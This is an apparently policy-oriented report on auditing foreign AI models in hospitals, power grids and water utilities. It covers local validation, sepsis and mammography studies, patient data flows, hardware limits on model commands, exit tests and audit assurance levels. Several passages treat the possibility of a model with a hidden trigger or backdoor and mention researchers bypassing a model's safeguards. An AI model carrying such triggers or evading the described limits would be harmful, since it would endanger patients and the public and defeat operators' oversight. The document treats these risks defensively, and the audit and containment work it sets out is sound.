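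In the second step, silent running, the model works on live cases but clinicians don't see its answers. Google's system ran this way at two services for about two months. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the threshold using mammograms from around 2016, and by 2023 the services had newer machines and the human readers had changed their habits. After two weeks the team raised the threshold, and recall fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the human rate, which only the first service met. Without silent running, hundreds of healthy women might have received worrying letters.

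*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites a larger surprise in a British programme, where a vendor's standard threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local adjustment reduced the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled it. Adjusting a threshold also takes a lot of data. In a related NHS study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre.

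The third step is a prospective study in which clinicians see the model's answers and can act on them, because a retrospective test can't show whether doctors will trust wrong answers or ignore right ones. Ideally, the hospital randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model, then compares diagnoses, treatment and harm.

The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the hospital uses the model. Suppose a screening service reads 500 mammograms a week and normally recalls 5% of women. By chance alone, the number of recalls will vary between about 15 and 35 a week, so staff would notice at once if the rate tripled but could miss a rise to 6% for months. They would see only about four cancers a week, too few to tell quickly whether the model had begun to miss some. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking one subgroup of women properly requires data on 150 to 200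 cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

Monitoring also gets harder when a model works. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record. A hospital can partly avoid this problem by also tracking the model's inputs, such as the share of missing blood tests or the mix of scanners.

### Epic's sepsis model

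The best-known failure of an unvalidated medical model happened in the country where the model was built. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three American health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had published little evidence on how well it worked.

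In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The model had produced a score every 15 minutes during each stay. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Just 7% of the patients with sepsis were people the model flagged and doctors had failed to treat in time.

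Epic and the researchers had measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores produced after the clinician had acted. One of them said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

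A follow-up on 77,000 adults found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on timing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, 62% before they met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, barely better than chance, before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered.

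Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. It fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

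These results apply only to locally trained copies, and doctors could see the alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, avoided the second problem by running the new version without showing doctors its alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 on the same 198,494 encounters under three official definitions of sepsis, so a vendor could truthfully quote any of the three. For the definition that gave 0.89, the AUROC dropped to 0.75 when the researchers used only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactic acid test, a common early step when sepsis is suspected.

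These researchers needed Epic's timestamped scores, the patients' records and a definition of sepsis that they chose themselves, but they did not have to reverse-engineer Epic's formula. A hospital should have what it needs to audit a foreign vendor's model in the same way, provided that its contract lets it keep the scores and publish its findings.

### Language models in hospitals

By spring 2025 more than 300 Chinese hospitals had reportedly adopted DeepSeek's models. This shows how quickly hospitals can install an open-weight model, but it is weak evidence of how well the model performs in patient care, in China or elsewhere.

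Published test results on medical knowledge are encouraging. In 2025 researchers in Germany tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on 125 patient cases covering common and rare diseases. The models did as well as GPT-4o and a Google model, and sometimes better. But whoever writes up a case has already picked out the relevant facts, which a doctor on a ward has to find in years of notes.

People may also fail to get the information a model can provide. A study led by the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Most of them had help from one of three language models developed abroad, while a control group did not. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. An auditor who tested only the models would have approved a service that didn't help its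 users.

A trial in Kenya had better results. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to check clinicians' decisions and warn them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they didn't feel better afterwards, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but chance could explain that difference. OpenAI took part in the study. Penda had fitted the tool to local guidelines and trained its staff to use it, so another clinic can't expect the same results from the model alone.

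UMC Utrecht could apply the four steps to its summaries. It could check the model's summaries of old files against lists of required facts, as the bank would with its loan files, then have the model summarise current files without anyone using the results. Once clinicians started using the summaries, the hospital could compare missed facts and time spent with and without the model. It could monitor the model by counting clinicians' corrections, although a fall in corrections might mean either that the model had improved or that clinicians had stopped reading carefully.

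### What device regulators ask of a foreign manufacturer

The law often treats AI software sold for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Device regulators have more power over foreign companies than the AI regulators described earlier, because a manufacturer that refuses an inspection can lose access to the market. The table lists the main rules for products that need outside review.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
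|---|---|---|---|
| Local representative | A US agent, who answers questions and helps schedule inspections | An authorised representative, who can share liability for defects | A UK Responsible Person, who registers the device |
| Foreign clinical data | Acceptable if the study followed good clinical practice | Acceptable; guidance asks whether the results transfer to European patients | Acceptable; most devices with the EU's CE mark need no separate British approval |
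| Site inspection | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect foreign sites | A certification company audits every year, and without warning at least every five years | EU audits cover CE-marked devices; British certifiers audit others |
| Planned updates | The FDA can approve them in advance | The certifier reviews significant changes; a 2025 proposal would allow advance plans | Joint principles with the US and Canada |

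(In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties will come on top of these.)

An advance plan for updates lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would stop the release. For example, the manufacturer might plan to retrain a model that reads mammograms for a new scanner and release it only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of images doesn't fall. The hospital should get a copy of the plan, because a threshold it set locally may no longer be right after an approved update.

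An approved model also still needs local validation. Most AI devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, often without a new prospective trial. Inspectors mainly check the manufacturer's records and procedures, so a good inspection is weak evidence of how the model will perform on patients in Utrecht.

### Clinical AI that avoids device review

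Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. DeepSeek and OpenAI offer general-purpose models, so a doctor can ask one for a diagnosis even though no device regulator has reviewed it for that use. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners, 20% said they used tools such as ChatGPT in their work, and more than a quarter of those used them to suggest possible diagnoses.

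American law also exempts some software designed to support clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the health professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach further, for example towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption suits a program that quotes a guideline better than it suits a language model, because the reasons a language model gives for its recommendations are unreliable.

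Countries treat note-taking software differently. In the United States, a program that records a consultation and drafts the notes generally isn't a medical device. NHS England's 2025 guidance says that such a program probably is one if it uses generative AI to summarise, and that it then needs at least the lowest class of registration. The manufacturer can declare that class itself, so a product can be registered in it without being tested by an outside body.

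A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool on Alibaba's Qwen may take on the manufacturer's duties. EU law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without a CE mark, if they document the design, monitor the results and can explain why no product on the market meets their patients' needs. Alibaba would have no duties under those rules, because it never offered Qwen as a medical product.

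An auditor should list clinical uses as well as products, including cases where staff paste notes into a public chatbot. Hospitals can look for these cases by checking network logs and by asking staff without threatening to punish them.

### Where patient data go

A foreign host may receive patients' names, diagnoses and test results, and the location of its server doesn't determine who can access them. Under EU data-protection law, a company that accesses a server in Frankfurt from China to open patient records has generally transferred those records to China. American authorities can order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed over in this way without France's approval, though he said it never had been. This matters for hospitals such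 as Montpellier and Utrecht, which use Microsoft's cloud.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited contracts that give Chinese companies access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the sender has removed the names. The rule would probably apply to a large American hospital that sent its records to DeepSeek's own service.

An auditor can start checking where data go by following one fictional patient's record through the system and listing every place that stores or processes it, including backups, error logs and subcontractors. The auditor needs to check settings as carefully as contracts. Some Azure deployments, for example, store data in the customer's chosen region but may process requests anywhere in the world, and Microsoft staff may review requests flagged by the company's filters unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

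The auditor then compares the documents with the network traffic. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers can block all outgoing connections and see whether anything stops working or tries to connect. For a hosted model, network logs show the first server that receives the data, and the hospital can inspect each request before encrypting it.

In the test of Google's mammogram reader, a computer at the hospital replaced patients' identities with codes before sending the images to the cloud. An auditor of such a system should look for names left in the image file's hidden fields or printed on the image itself. Somebody with the key to the codes can still link the records to patients, and unusual details may identify a patient without the key.

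To trace data beyond the first server, the auditor depends on the host's logs, the host's contract and reports from the host's own auditors. A record for a fictional patient with a unique telephone number or email address can sometimes expose a leak, but only if somebody uses the number or address, so this test would not detect a host that quietly copied the records for an intelligence agency.

### When good outcomes can replace an explanation

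Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it helped. A hospital can accept an opaque model on similar grounds if a trial measured results that matter to patients, in similar patients, using the same version of the model in the same way.

Breast screening comes closest to this standard. In Sweden's MASAI trial, a Dutch AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* summarises the early results, in which radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms and did 44% less reading. In the final results, published in 2026 and covering more than 100,000 women, cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). A Swedish clinic can rely on these results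 without knowing how the system recognises a tumour.

A model changes with each update and its inputs change with each scanner, whereas a lithium tablet has the same ingredients everywhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that a result for one version of this system, Transpara 1.7.0, doesn't support a claim about Transpara in general. A hospital with newer software or different scanners would have to show that the trial still applies, and knowing which features the model relies on would make that much easier.

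Outcome evidence is weaker for rare harms, because even a large trial may include only a few patients with an unusual disease. Outcome evidence also can't rule out a hidden trigger that nobody used during the trial. Accurate predictions don't necessarily improve outcomes. Wong and colleagues' study wasn't designed to test whether Epic's new sepsis model reduces deaths, so a hospital can't yet use the model's higher AUROC as proof that it does.

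## What an audit requires in infrastructure

An audit in electricity, water or telecommunications examines the consequences of a model's errors more than how often the model is right. The failures a grid operator fears most can cut off a whole region but happen only once in several years, so the operator rarely gets the kind of evidence a hospital can gather from thousands of patients about whether a model helps them.

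The most detailed official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (a different body from CAISI), wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre and agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks. According to the guidance, current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary office systems.

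### Four jobs for a model

The depth of the audit depends on what stands between the model's output and the equipment.

If a water company's technician asks Qwen why a pump is vibrating, the technician still decides what to do. The auditor can compare a sample of answers with manuals and repair records, then check whether technicians notice wrong advice. CISA suggests training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

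A model's forecast often goes straight into another program without anyone reading it. For example, a mobile network might switch off some transmitters at night because a model predicts little traffic. The auditor has to find every program that uses the forecast and test what each one does with a bad forecast.

Models can also write software for industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and start motors. Such a program may run for 20 years, long after the operator has stopped using the model that wrote it, so the auditor examines the program more than the model. Engineers should review every line, partly because tests have found security flaws in code from both Chinese and American models. They should then run the program on the type of controller the operator uses, since a timing error may never appear on a laptop.

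A model that controls equipment directly needs the most thorough audit. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises limiting direct control unless a human is involved. Human approval is a weak protection if staff get 200 requests in a shift, so the auditor should count the requests and check how often staff refuse them.

### Limits on what the model can do

No test of a model can rule out a hidden trigger or a very rare mistake, but engineers can prove a lot about a short program that checks the model's commands. Suppose a waterworks lets a foreign model set the chlorine dose. A separate controller accepts only doses between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre, and only changes of up to 0.1 at a time. Engineers can test those limits completely. The controller would reject a dose of 20 milligrams per litre even if the model were malicious.

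The limits must also cover sequences of commands. Any single command to start a pump may be safe, but 50 starts in an hour could burn out the motor and send pressure waves through the pipes.

The waterworks also needs a safety shutdown that works without the model. A second chlorine sensor further along the pipe could close the dosing valve through its own wiring. If the shutdown relied on the same sensor as the model, one faulty sensor would make both fail.

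Network separation limits what an attacker or a foreign vendor can reach. CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data to the AI system without giving that system standing access. A one-way gateway, whose hardware carries data in only one direction, suits a model that only watches for faults. A forecast has to come back into the control room, but the operator can restrict the return path to a small file of numbers and check that each number falls within an expected range.

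Staff must be able to work without the computers. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. Telecoms companies may find this harder. In July 2022 engineers at Rogers, a Canadian company, removed a filter during a network update, which caused a flood of routing data that cut off more than 12 million customers. A review for Canada's telecoms regulator found that an algorithm had lowered the risk rating for this step from high to low because earlier steps had gone well. The engineers couldn't reach the failed equipment remotely because their management network depended on the same core network. An auditor should watch staff carry out a manual restart instead of only reading the plan for one.

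Finally, CISA wants the AI system to have its own identity in the logs, so investigators can tell its actions from a person's. The logs should include commands that the limits blocked, because a sudden rise in blocked commands may be the first sign that the model or its inputs have changed.

### Testing on simulators and real controllers

Operators can't short-circuit a live power line to see how a model reacts. CISA recommends testing first on simple test systems, then on realistic ones that include real control hardware, and only then in service. For water, the early tests could use EPANET, a free American program that calculates pressure and flow in pipe networks.

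In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer solves the equations of a simulated grid thousands of times a second and turns the results into the signals that real sensors would send. A real controller receives these signals and issues commands, and the computer calculates their effect on the simulated grid. The testers can bring down a power line in a simulated storm, delay the model's answer by two seconds or remove half the sensors without any customer losing power.

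Corrupted readings deserve as much attention as missing ones. A sensor can freeze at its last value, drift slowly, report in the wrong unit or jump at random. A frozen value is particularly dangerous because it looks normal. In August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working about two hours before a blackout that affected some 50 million people. For more than an hour, the utility's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

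Testers can't try every combination of faults. With 200 sensors and these four kinds of fault, there are 800 single faults but 318,400 pairs. At one minute per test, the single faults take about 13 hours and the pairs take 221 days, and a real controller can't run faster than real time. Testers should therefore focus on sensors that are likely to fail together because they share a cable or power supply. The simulator also contains only the physics and faults that its builders thought to include.

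### Supply-chain rules for the American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes security standards for the continent's main power grid. In the United States, these standards become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018) approved the first version of CIP-013, which requires utilities to plan for security risks in the equipment and software they buy. A related standard requires them to verify, where possible, that software is unaltered and comes from its stated source. The hash checks described earlier would verify this for a model's files.

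FERC (2025) found gaps in these standards and gave NERC 18 months to fix them. The deadline is March 2027 if the 18 months run from the order's issue in September 2025, as the order states, or May 2027 if they run from its effective date in November, as FERC's summary states. NERC has drafted new versions, and Johnson (2026) presented them to the industry in *2025-06 Project Update*. CIP-013-4 was still a proposal in July 2026, according to Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*. FERC would still have to approve it, so utilities probably won't have to comply before 2028.

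These standards mainly cover systems whose failure could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand may fall outside them, although a bad forecast can leave too few power stations running. FERC's order would extend the supply-chain rules to other equipment on the same protected network, so they could cover a forecasting server inside the control room.

In March, FERC (2026) also approved basic security controls for less critical systems, to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack on many of them at once. American water utilities have no comparable federal standards, but WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed CISA's voluntary guidance on to them.

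### European network-security law

The EU's NIS2 directive covers operators in all three sectors. It requires them to manage cyber risks, including those from their direct suppliers, and to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. As with DORA in finance, a developer that only publishes model weights may not count as a supplier.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act to tighten rules on high-risk suppliers, a change aimed largely at companies such as Huawei. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* (2026) explains that the revision would bar operators covered by NIS2 from using such suppliers' components in their key systems, and that operators could face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from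 China’s Huawei* (2026) reports that the plan covered 18 sectors, including electricity and water supply, and gave mobile operators 36 months to remove key components.

Member states have since weakened it. In late November they dropped the power to designate whole countries as security risks because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. Regulators could still ban individual companies' products. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments also want a more flexible deadline for mobile operators.

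The proposal isn't law yet. Under the provisional timetable in Tar and Newman (2026), a European Parliament committee votes in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March. It is unclear whether a free model file would count as a supplier's component.

### When a developer or government withdraws a model

A contract for 99.9% availability allows about nine hours of downtime a year. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days, about 49 times as long. Contracts usually excuse downtime when the supplier is obeying a government order.

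Anthropic cut off American users too because it couldn't check nationality in real time, as TechnoMag's *Anthropic Restores Global Access to Claude Fable 5* explains. *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, on the Russian site The Geek, says the company had 90 minutes to comply but gives no source for the figure. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. Access to the more powerful Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, but only for certain American organisations.

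American developers also restrict access by choice. OpenAI blocked its API in China in July 2024. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to companies whose main office is in the EU. Its rules for Llama also forbid uses that risk bodily harm, including the operation of critical infrastructure. A utility should have its lawyers read the licence before starting months of tests.

China may restrict its models too. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some leading models. Companies must already register exports of these technologies, even though the rules are still in draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export, but open-source technology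 that is already public would be exempt.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the controls would not cover access through websites and APIs. This exemption would be of little help to infrastructure operators, who have the strongest reasons to avoid hosted services and run the weights on an isolated network.

The draft's size threshold is two trillion weights, far more than a load-forecasting model needs. Press accounts differ on whether a model trained on "important data" would also have to be large or highly ranked to fall under the controls. If it would not, the controls might cover even a small forecasting model trained on Chinese grid records.

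Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. The developer can still withhold the weights of new versions, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen model, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*.

### How to run an exit test

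An exit test removes the model to see whether the operator can manage without it. For a hosted model, engineers block the service's network address and disable the access key. After one announced rehearsal, they should run the test without warning the shift staff. The auditor records how long the staff take to notice, how long they take to switch to the fallback and how much worse the fallback performs. A supervisor can restore the model if the test endangers the supply.

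A one-hour test mainly checks whether an operator can switch to its fallback. After the Fable 5 suspension, an operator should also try running on the fallback for about three weeks, long enough for tired staff and postponed work to become a problem.

An operator that hosts the model on its own computers needs a different test, in which its engineers rebuild the service from stored copies on an empty computer with no internet connection. They may discover that the software checks a licence online, downloads a missing component when it starts, or depends on settings that only one former employee knew. Once the service runs, they repeat old test cases and compare the results.

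The replacement shouldn't depend on the same government or company as the original. A Danish water company that replaced one hosted American model with another would have no protection against an order that covered both.

### A load forecast for a control room

Suppose an American grid operator downloads a small open-weight forecasting model from a Chinese developer. Average demand is 10,000 megawatts (MW), the winter peak is 14,000 MW and the operator keeps 1,000 MW of generation in reserve. Every hour, the model predicts demand for the next 48 hours from recent demand, the weather forecast and the calendar. Staff use the predictions to decide which power stations to start, some of which need half a day's notice.

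Forecasters often report the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{y_t}$$

where $y_t$ is the demand in hour $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast and $n$ is the number of hours. Imagine that the model's error is 1.5% in every hour of the year except the ten coldest, when it predicts 8% too little. At the winter peak the shortfall is 1,120 MW, more than the whole reserve, and the operator may have to cut off customers. Yet those ten hours raise the annual average error by less than 0.01 percentage points. The auditor should therefore ask for the worst hours as well as the average, and count underestimates separately.

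The table lists the main hazards. All tests on past data should use the weather forecasts issued at the time. If testers use the weather that actually occurred, the model will seem to perform better than it would have in service.

| Hazard | Test | Response in service |
|---|---|---|
| Far too low a forecast in extreme cold | Past cold spells, then simulated colder ones | Hold extra reserve on very cold days |
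| A wrong input | Freeze the temperature for six hours; send Celsius instead of Fahrenheit | Alert staff and use the fallback |
| An unfamiliar calendar | Thanksgiving; the 23-hour and 25-hour days when clocks change | Staff correct the forecast |
| No forecast, or a late one | Stop the server in the middle of a shift | Switch to the fallback automatically |
| A small, steady error in one direction | Average the errors each week, keeping plus and minus signs | Investigate and retrain |

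The calendar tests matter because mainland China doesn't change its clocks, so a model trained only on Chinese records would have had no examples of a 23-hour day. Before relying on the model, the operator should also run it alongside the current forecast for a summer and a winter without acting on its output. Staff can practise on the control room's training simulator with a deliberately wrong forecast while the auditor checks whether they notice the error.

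As a fallback, the operator could keep a simple formula that forecasts demand from temperature and demand at the same hour a week earlier. It should run all the time and alert staff when its forecast differs from the AI model's by more than 500 MW. The system shouldn't automatically use the formula's forecast when they differ, because the formula may be the one that is wrong on a record-breaking day. The two forecasts should also use different weather suppliers, or one bad weather forecast could make both wrong without triggering the alert.

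Some faults would stay hidden even after all this. If five years of records contain three severe cold spells and the model handled all of them well, its true failure rate in such weather could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Demand also changes as households install heat pumps, and large new customers can behave in unfamiliar ways. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost at once, cutting demand by about 1,500 MW. A hidden trigger could be a date or a rare weather pattern that the test records don't contain.

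The operator's own actions can create another hidden fault. If the operator asks factories to use less power on the coldest days, the records show lower demand than there would have been without the request. A model retrained on those records will underestimate demand on the next cold day, and the error will appear only when the factories can't cut their use again.

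## Standards of evidence and the choice to exclude, restrict or permit

After a year of tests, the grid operator still couldn't rule out that someone had set its forecasting model to fail on a chosen date. The bank and the hospital have similar gaps in their evidence. Someone at each institution has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and that decision is easier to defend if the standard was set before anyone saw the results.

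### What a standard can settle

A useful standard specifies the claim, the auditor's access and competence, the test, the pass mark and the contents of the report. For the bank's loan-file summariser, the claim could be that one version of Qwen, identified by its hashes, makes a serious error in at most 1% of summaries. The auditor gets the weights and runs the bank's test, which the model passes if no more than three of its summaries of 775 past loan files contain serious errors. The auditor has tested language models before and doesn't answer to the team that picked Qwen. The report describes every failure and lists what the auditor couldn't examine.

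If the standard required only "appropriate accuracy testing", one auditor could use 50 easy files and another 775 difficult ones, and both could report a pass. Even a precise standard can't establish that a 1% error rate is tolerable, because that depends on what an error costs the borrower and the bank.

A standard can specify what the auditor should conclude if Alibaba withholds its training records, even though it can't compel Alibaba to release them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A Chinese developer might reply that Chinese law forbids the disclosure. This may be a fair excuse, but the auditor still lacks the evidence, so the report should note this either way.

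### Why a management certificate says little about a model

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to run its AI work. Auditors from a certification company read the documents, interview staff and return every year. The certificate normally lasts three years.

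Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a procedure for testing models before release. It is weak evidence about the test results, because the standard sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on successful jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate, but in 2026 Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of its Fable 5 model.

The certificate can also outlast the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so a three-year certificate could span many models that didn't exist when the auditors first visited. The certificate's scope may also be narrower than a customer assumes. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, tells auditors to collect any ISO 42001 reports, then check that the scope included the training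 environments, data pipelines and deployment systems, and that the company fixed earlier faults.

A management certificate is more useful as evidence for a hosted model than for a downloaded one. UMC Utrecht depends every day on how its supplier handles updates, incidents and patient data. Once a bank has downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's procedures can no longer affect that copy, and the certificate is at most indirect evidence about how Alibaba trained the model.

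### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a developer justifies. Each level in the table also requires the access listed for the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Main evidence and access | Doubt that remains | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, word probabilities, filters the auditor can switch off, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
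| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training data and logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; long-running or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Compromised monitoring; tampered hardware; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
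| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown weaknesses in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of API tests found no sign that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might reproduce the company's own capability tests and confirm that the company followed its release rules. An AAL-3 auditor might confirm that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

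The cost estimates are rough. Only AAL-1 was achievable when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year if companies invested in it. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might be possible during 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

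The levels apply to whole companies because a good result for one model can mislead auditors about the rest. An auditor might examine a well-controlled public product while the company's staff use an internal version with far wider permissions. This matters less to a bank that uses a single model, but the related problem of configuration drift still affects it. A relaxed filter or a newly enabled tool can make a system riskier even when the weights stay the same.

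Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues think that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Anyone who fears that a developer has planted a backdoor for a hostile government therefore needs something like AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might eventually use AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. A Chinese developer might accept unannounced inspections under a treaty, but it is very unlikely to accept them to win one bank's business.

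### What level a foreign model could reach

The bank's downloaded copy of Qwen doesn't fit anywhere on this scale. The bank has more technical access to the model than AAL-2 requires. It can read the weights, fine-tune the model and confirm its identity with a hash, whereas an AAL-2 auditor relies on statistical signatures to match the audited model to the deployed one. But the bank has no access to the developer's organisation, and even AAL-1 calls for written statements from the company and interviews with key staff. The framework assumes that the developer takes an active part.

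A strict reading of the criteria would put the bank's audit below AAL-1. A more informative label would be "white-box tests of one model, with no evidence from the developer". The lack of developer evidence greatly weakens a claim that the model contains no hidden behaviour, but it hardly affects a claim about errors in loan summaries, because the bank can count those itself.

An ordinary customer of a foreign hosted model also falls short of AAL-1, since few services let customers switch off the filters or compare several versions. A cooperative developer could provide that access. OpenAI gave METR's investigators some AAL-2 access, such as staff interviews and incident records, but only to answer seven questions about one event. UMC Utrecht probably couldn't justify $300,000 for its own audit. Ten hospitals sharing an audit would pay $30,000 to $60,000 each, and each would still have to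 test the model on its own patients' records.

A foreign auditor could reach AAL-1 or AAL-2 for DeepSeek's own service only if the company agreed and Chinese law allowed it. AAL-3 looks unattainable, because a foreign auditor is unlikely to get authority to examine every system and decision at a company in Hangzhou.

### Guidance from NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the EU

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage the risks of AI. In January 2026 NIST issued a draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmark tests of language models and reporting the results. The guide should make evaluations easier to compare, but neither document sets pass marks for models used in a bank or hospital.

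The Cloud Security Alliance published two sets of audit guidelines in June 2026. The version for model developers is written for auditors who can inspect training records and talk to the engineers, so it helps little when a developer won't answer questions. The version for users, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), is more practical for a bank. It tells customers not to rely solely on a provider's audits, to keep the staff who run an AI system from controlling its assessment, and to record a formal decision whenever they postpone fixing a risk. Many of its checks cover whether a policy or process exists, so a hospital could satisfy them and still have a model that leaves out patients' allergies.

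The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding standard in all three sectors. Its high-risk category includes AI that scores people's creditworthiness, AI safety components in electricity and water supply, and medical AI that needs outside review as a device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the design, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and security. Technical standards are supposed to specify what those duties mean in practice, but the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline.

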